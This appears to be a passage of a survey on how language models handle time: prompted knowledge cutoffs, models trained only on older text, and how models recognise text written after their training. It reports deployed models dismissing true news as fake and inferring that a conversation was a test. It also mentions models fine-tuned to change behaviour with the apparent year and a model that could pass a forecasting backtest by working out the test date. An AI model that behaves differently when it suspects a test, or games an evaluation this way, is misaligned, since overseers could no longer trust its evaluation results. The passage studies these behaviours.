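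A publication date is only a rough label, because an article from 2014 may describe 1989. Later researchers built time further into the model. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes models that use timestamps in the attention calculation, and models trained to date documents and restore masked time expressions. *TiMoE* (2025) uses expert models for different periods and switches off those from after the question's date. On its own set of dated questions, its best versions were about 3% more accurate than ordinary models of similar size that had the date in the prompt.

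Zhao and colleagues showed that a model trained without timestamps can also learn to answer as of a chosen year. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 5,000 questions with the answers that were correct in a target year, without mentioning the year. They chose questions that the model had already answered correctly in some of ten attempts, so that it would learn which of its stored answers to prefer instead of learning new facts.

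Fine-tuning the model to target 2022 raised its accuracy on that year's answers by up to 62% relative to the original model. Targeting 2010 raised accuracy to as much as 2.8 times the original level. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the fine-tuning data, so the model had applied the target year to facts it wasn't fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning also worked better than adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five examples to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured only facts, so it is unknown whether the model's verb tense also changed.

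### Instructions to forget

A model that answers as if it were 2010 when asked to may still use later information in a forecast. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an instruction can prevent this. They told the model that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and to assume it had never learned anything later, however obvious it seemed.

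They wrote three sets of questions:

- **Facts** (675 questions) ask directly about something that changed, such as who is president of the United States with a cutoff in 2022.
- **Word meanings** (303 questions) ask for a definition. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock.
- **Indirect consequences** (689 questions) depend on a later event that the question doesn't mention. With a cutoff in 2018, a model asked when the Tokyo Olympics will take place should say 2020, because it can't know that the pandemic will delay them to 2021.

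On average, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o succeeded on 82.5% of the facts and 70.0% of the word meanings, but only 19.2% of the indirect consequences. For one of the two prompts, the next table compares two of these models with two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Indirect consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
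| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |

The scores for word meanings are weaker evidence than they look, because a definition counts as a success if it is relatively closer to the old meaning than the model's original definition was. A model that only reworded its answer could pass about half the time.

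For the indirect questions, a success is any change from the answer the model gives without a cutoff. A model that already gives the older answer without one, perhaps because it doesn't know about the change, is counted as failing if it gives the same answer again. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that every model they tested answered correctly without a cutoff. With the same prompt and the same definition of success, GPT-4o then scored 56.7% instead of 14.4%. So the difference between direct and indirect questions is probably smaller than in Gao and colleagues' averages.

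Asai and colleagues also tried to improve the prompt by asking the model to restate its cutoff in a short sentence, recall a few relevant facts with their years, and then answer. The share of correct answers to indirect questions rose from 39.0% to 58.6% in Llama 3.3 70B, from 50.5% to 66.4% in GPT-4o and from 61.6% to 70.2% in GPT-OSS-120B.

Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its score from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning leads the model to recall events from after the cutoff. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the success of the reasoning models, unless they are better at detecting that a recalled event is too late to use.

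Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events from the 13th century on had ever occurred, with a prompted cutoff up to nine years before the event. The basic prompt succeeded in 72.0% of cases on average and the combined prompt in 89.5%. But the right answer under a cutoff was always "no", so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%. The results show that the combined prompt made the model deny more events, but the test didn't measure whether the model still affirmed events from before the cutoff.

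An instruction works much less well for exact figures. In the financial test by Qian and colleagues, declaring a past date did not change accuracy. In the test's simulated backtest, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions for months before the end of its measured knowledge, and 82% of those predictions were correct. Its accuracy for later months was 39%.

Both results make sense if the instruction helps a model choose between stored answers but does not erase any of them. For the presidency, the model has stored the earlier answer and can give it. For next month's share price, there is no earlier correct answer, so the stored figure still influences its response.

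### Models that never read later text

The surest way to keep later knowledge out of a model is to exclude it from the training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, with cutoffs at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. Each model's instruction data also comes from documents of its own period, because ordinary post-training could introduce later facts. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) takes the same precaution and describes the accuracy of such a model as a conservative lower bound, the forecasting accuracy that remains without leakage.

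Limiting a model's training data by date makes the model less capable. Qian and colleagues tested eleven date-limited models from three families, including the 2014 DatedGPT, on financial facts. The models often chose the first option whatever the question, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible values instead. Accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after each cutoff, while guessing gives about 27%. The models showed no measurable knowledge of the months before or after their cutoffs, so the test can't confirm that the cutoffs hold. *DatedGPT* reports better evidence from perplexity, which indicates that each model's knowledge stops at its cutoff year.

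Larger versions are narrowing the gap. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports models with up to 4 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. Their common-sense reasoning and language comprehension approach those of Gemma 3 4B and the original LLaMA 7B, which are still far weaker than the models people use for forecasting today.

Other teams have moved the cutoff back a century. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a 1913 cutoff and surveys similar projects, including Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Scanning adds modern text to old books, so training on them doesn't guarantee a clean cutoff. For example, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

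Talkie, the largest of these historical models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained only on text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls it a "vintage" language model. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, reports that the training text contains 260 billion tokens and that the instruction data for the chat version comes from reference works of the period. The training text is free to use because American copyright currently covers only works from 1931 onward.

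### Two ways to score a historical voice

Such a model may represent the past better or worse than a modern one, depending on the test. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question names a context. In one, the model must say how central Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead, while a British government report from 1882 gave Macaulay the credit.

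Underwood and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. Likelihood scoring checks whether the model gives a higher probability per token to the period answer than to wrong or anachronistic ones. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and a Claude model compares it with answers from the period. The table shows likelihood scores as percentages and free-generation scores as points out of 100, so only scores from the same method are comparable.

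| Method | Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Talkie 1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Likelihood | Talkie web, base | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Likelihood | Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |
| Likelihood | Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Likelihood | Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Free generation | Talkie 1930, chat | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
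| Free generation | GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Free generation | GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| Free generation | GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie scores highest in every likelihood category. The most informative comparison is with its web-trained counterpart of the same size, because it comes closest to isolating the effect of the training period. But the answers to the first two types of question are long enough for style to determine their probability. Modern models can score below chance on these questions because they assign higher probability to the style of an anachronistic answer. Talkie's lead is smaller on knowledge questions, and fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on period text gave it most of Talkie's advantage on missing text without improving its knowledge.

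In free generation, Talkie does far worse than recent commercial models. A separate classifier dated the chat version's answers an average of 12.6 years too late, compared with 4.0 years for GPT-6 Astra. Training only on old text therefore isn't enough for a model to distinguish one decade from another. But the comparison doesn't show that a period cutoff makes a model worse at writing in a historical voice, because the commercial models are very likely much larger and can reason before they answer. Talkie's instruction tuning also seems poorly suited to the questions.

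The context stated in a prompt affects commercial models too. When Underwood and colleagues paired their questions with the wrong contexts, GPT-5.4's score for writing in context fell from 68.0 to 54.3. A prompt can move a strong model towards a particular time and place, even though the model keeps everything it learned about later years. The text it writes still reads as pastiche in places, with "thees and thous" where no Victorian novelist would have used them, and women who are too pious.

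A model generating text freely only has to produce one plausible answer, which may be enough for a classroom chatbot. But a historian measuring how the acceptability of a piece of advice changed between 1850 and 1910 needs reliable probabilities for many different passages. Underwood and colleagues judge that none of the models they tested, including Talkie, is good enough for that yet.

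## Whether models can tell later text from text of their training period

All the text a model trains on predates its cutoff, but much of the text it processes in use was written later. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists a training cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a release date of 19 February 2026, so the model's newest training text was already about a year old at release. The gap between cutoff and release was about two months for Claude Opus 5.

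A model that can't recognise text written after its training cutoff may treat a true report as false because its training data contains nothing about the event. It may also accept a fabricated report because the event could have happened since the cutoff. An assistant with a search tool risks both mistakes, since search results mix recent news with satire and errors.

Recognising a later date can itself be a problem in a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a test run in 2025 that includes a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in 2025 nobody could yet have confirmed a "yes". A model that works out when the test is taking place can answer "no" without forecasting. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that researchers have also fine-tuned models to change their behaviour with the apparent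 year.

### An explicit date, an unfamiliar event or a contradiction

Possible signs that a text was written after a model's training period include an explicit date, names and events missing from the training data, and conflicts with facts the model has stored, but each of these also occurs in earlier text.

An explicit date is the easiest clue to read, but it may be the date a text is about, not when it was written. Some budgets, forecasts and science fiction written before 2025 mention 2026. Publication dates can also be wrong. *Pitfalls* shows a search result dated 14 January 2024 that mentions a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

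Unfamiliar names are a weaker sign that a text is from after the cutoff, because a model also has no record of most local events from before it. A later event also does not necessarily affect the model's output. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that the OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense after the names of later events, and that this preference was even stronger after supervised fine-tuning.

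A true report of a new president can contradict a model's training data, just as a false claim can. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns developers that the model may revert to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for instance by claiming that crabs are fictional. The guide recommends stating that the supplied context is the only source of truth for the session. This should make the model follow the context, but it doesn't help the model judge whether the context is true.

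### Two headlines about a new mayor

Heron, the invented model, has training data that ends in December 2024 and names Tom Reyes as the mayor of Port Ellery, an invented town. The table shows which signals five invented headlines would give.

| Headline | Origin | Later date | Unfamiliar name | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Whitlock sworn in as mayor of Port Ellery | True report, 2026 | no | yes | yes |
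| Dana Whitcombe sworn in as mayor of Port Ellery | Hoax, 2023 | no | yes | yes |
| Port Ellery council delays vote on parking fees | True report, 2026 | no | no | no |
| Port Ellery chess club elects Ines Marlow | True report, 2019 | no | yes | no |
| Port Ellery under water, 4 March 2041 | Short story, 1998 | yes | no | no |

The first two headlines differ only in a surname, and Heron has no information about either person, so it can't tell from the headlines alone which one is true. More training on text from before 2025 wouldn't help, because Whitlock took office later. The third headline is also later text, but nothing in it indicates that.

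Heron could still do better than guessing on average. If Port Ellery elects a mayor every four years and last did so in 2021, a new mayor in 2026 is plausible. Many hoaxes also read differently from news. Twenty newspapers naming Whitlock would be much stronger evidence than one headline, unless the same person wrote all twenty articles.

### Deployed models that rejected the date

Several reports from 2025 and 2026 describe models that treated the true date or true news as false. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported the best-known case after testing Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite his post, and BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* gives a fuller account.

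The model kept answering that the year was 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it responded that he was uploading AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. He then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. With the tool on, the model's searches confirmed the headlines he had shown it, and its reply accepted the date and apologised.

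The headlines were the same, but they now came from the search tool instead of the user, so the source may have mattered more than the content. A single conversation can't establish this, because the model may instead have changed its answer as evidence accumulated.

In a September 2025 post that van Adrichem and colleagues also cite, the software developer Simon Willison describes asking Nano Banana, Google's image model, for key events of December 2024. The model answered that this date was in the future, although its documented training cutoff was June 2025. If the documented cutoff is right, missing training data can't explain the error, but the model may have been treating an earlier year as the present.

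A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), describes a similar error in a programming task. In its reasoning, the model described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to an error in the clock on the user's computer. When the user questioned this, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) gives the most detailed examples. In it, a regular user of Gemini 3 Pro quotes the reasoning that the model displayed before its answers in February 2026. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had described news from 2026 as a sign of "alternate reality or satire".

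In another example, the user asked about the vice president hosting a radio and video show from the White House. The model's reasoning called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that this was a test of how it handled future scenarios. The prompt gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, which is the obvious way to prevent this mistake, but the reasoning treated it as further evidence of a test.

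The user adds that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after generating many tokens about hypothetical scenarios. A test that scored only the final answers would therefore miss most of the problem. The model's displayed reasoning is also generated text, so it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

One possible cause is that past-tense accounts of events in 2026 are almost always fiction, hypothetical exercises or typing errors in text from before 2025, but are usually news when the model is in use. A model that has learned from the older text will misjudge the news, and a correct date in the prompt won't necessarily help, because fiction and exercises state dates too. This would explain the displayed reasoning, but nobody has tested it on Gemini. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests another cause, training against prompt injection,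 in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Such training might make a model more suspicious of surprising text in general.

These reports come from people who noticed something odd, so they don't show how often the error occurs. They also all concern Google's models. The long gap between Gemini's cutoff and release may contribute, but the error with Gemini 2.5 appeared only about three months after January 2025, the documented cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

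### Stating the date and using it

A model may also state the right date and then fail to use it. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (January 2026) reported answers to whether 2027 was next year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said no, gave the date as 15 January 2026, and then corrected itself. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, also said no at first, then worked out the right answer from the current year. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, gave the current year as 2026 but said 2027 was two years away. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

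The first "no" would have been correct in 2025. It may come from an association learned in training, while the correction uses the date in the prompt. That would resemble the difference in OLMo 2 between the year that governs verb tense and the year the model states. A few news anecdotes can't confirm this, and the same mistake could be an arithmetic error.

Developers try to prevent such errors through the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's website and mobile apps use it to give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. According to the same page, updates to these prompts don't apply to the API. Other companies that build on Claude through the API may therefore have to supply the date themselves.

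Anthropic has also used the system prompt to change how Claude describes unfamiliar news. PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's system prompt updates* quotes a 2024 instruction to Claude 3.5 Sonnet never to claim or imply that events are unverified rumours. Anthropic probably added it because the model had been making such claims, though the instruction alone doesn't prove that.

A date that a model's vendor adds to the prompt can interfere with one that a developer sets. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (2026), a developer told several OpenAI models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February and rated its confidence as high. The developer attributes this to OpenAI inserting its own date into the prompt.

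### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose a detector for text written after a model's cutoff flags 90% of later texts (its sensitivity) and 10% of earlier ones (its false-positive rate). If 1 input in 100 is later text, then 10,000 inputs include 100 later texts and 9,900 earlier ones. The detector flags 90 of the later texts and 990 of the earlier ones, so only 90 of the 1,080 flagged texts, or 8.3%, are actually later text.

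In general, with sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and a share p of later text among the inputs,

share of alarms that are right = s p / (s p + f (1 − p))

The next table shows results for the same detector on different mixtures of 10,000 inputs. The last column is the share of inputs without an alarm that are earlier text.

| Later text among inputs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
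|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 8,100 | 100 | 98.8% | 50% |

An experiment with equal numbers of earlier and later headlines corresponds to the third row. A researcher who reports 90% accuracy from it can't assume that texts flagged as later will be correctly flagged as often in use. An assistant that summarises old contracts may be close to the first row, while one that searches for today's news may be close to the last. For the news assistant, the problem is the later texts that the detector misses, because half the texts it labels as earlier are in fact later.

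If 1% of texts were written after the training period, a detector's false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1% for 90% of the texts it flags to be later ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a detector that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate.

Combining several texts could help. Suppose an input contains three headlines, either all earlier or all later, and the detector's errors on them are independent. An alarm is nine times as likely for a later headline as for an earlier one, so each alarm multiplies the odds that the headlines are later by 9. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, one alarm gives a probability of 8.3%, two give 45% and three give 88%. But errors on related headlines are rarely independent. If the detector mistakes one report about an obscure chess club for later text, it will probably mistake the next one too.

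### What a convincing test needs

If a linear probe on Heron's activations separated 2024 headlines from 2025 headlines with 90% accuracy, that alone would not show that Heron represents a text as later than its training data. The probe might only be dating the headlines by their topics, as probes can do for headlines within the training period. It might also be responding to any event that Heron has no record of, whenever that event took place.

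To reduce the first problem, the researcher can pair headlines on the same subject from the two years, such as two reports on interest-rate decisions, match them by newspaper and length, and remove every explicit date. The system prompt should contain the same date for both groups, and the researcher has to check that the vendor hasn't added another.

Invented headlines can test whether the probe detects later events or only unfamiliar ones. They should describe events that never happened but would have been plausible in 2024, using that year's names and vocabulary. If the probe flags them as often as it flags real headlines from 2025, it is responding to unfamiliar events. If a language model writes the headlines, it may leave a recognisable style that the probe could use to tell them from real news.

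A static-embedding baseline shows how well the words alone distinguish later text from text of the training period. The researcher fits the same kind of classifier to averaged static word vectors, and only accuracy above that baseline counts as evidence about how Heron processes the text. The vectors should come from text up to Heron's cutoff, since otherwise they would contain associations from 2025. Words too new to have a vector need separate treatment, because a missing vector is itself a sign that the text is later.

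*Pitfalls* reports that weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no forecasting questions that other researchers had generated from news articles. The questions contained shortcuts, partly because newspapers mostly report things that happened. A data set of earlier and later headlines could easily contain shortcuts too.

As a further check, a researcher could compare how well two DatedGPT models distinguish headlines from 2019 and 2020. One probe would be fitted to the model whose training data ends in 2019, and another to the model whose data ends in 2024. Both models would be given the same headlines, so a higher score for the 2019 model would suggest that its cutoff matters. Equal scores would be harder to interpret, because the 2024 model could be using what it learned about when the events of 2020 happened.

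The researcher should also leave out the months around the cutoff, where the model's knowledge becomes sparse and the documented date may be wrong. If the probe passes all these checks, an intervention can test whether the model uses the signal. If it does, moving the activation for a true later headline along the probe's direction should change whether Heron classifies the headline as false. Doing the same for an invented headline from 2024 should have much less effect.
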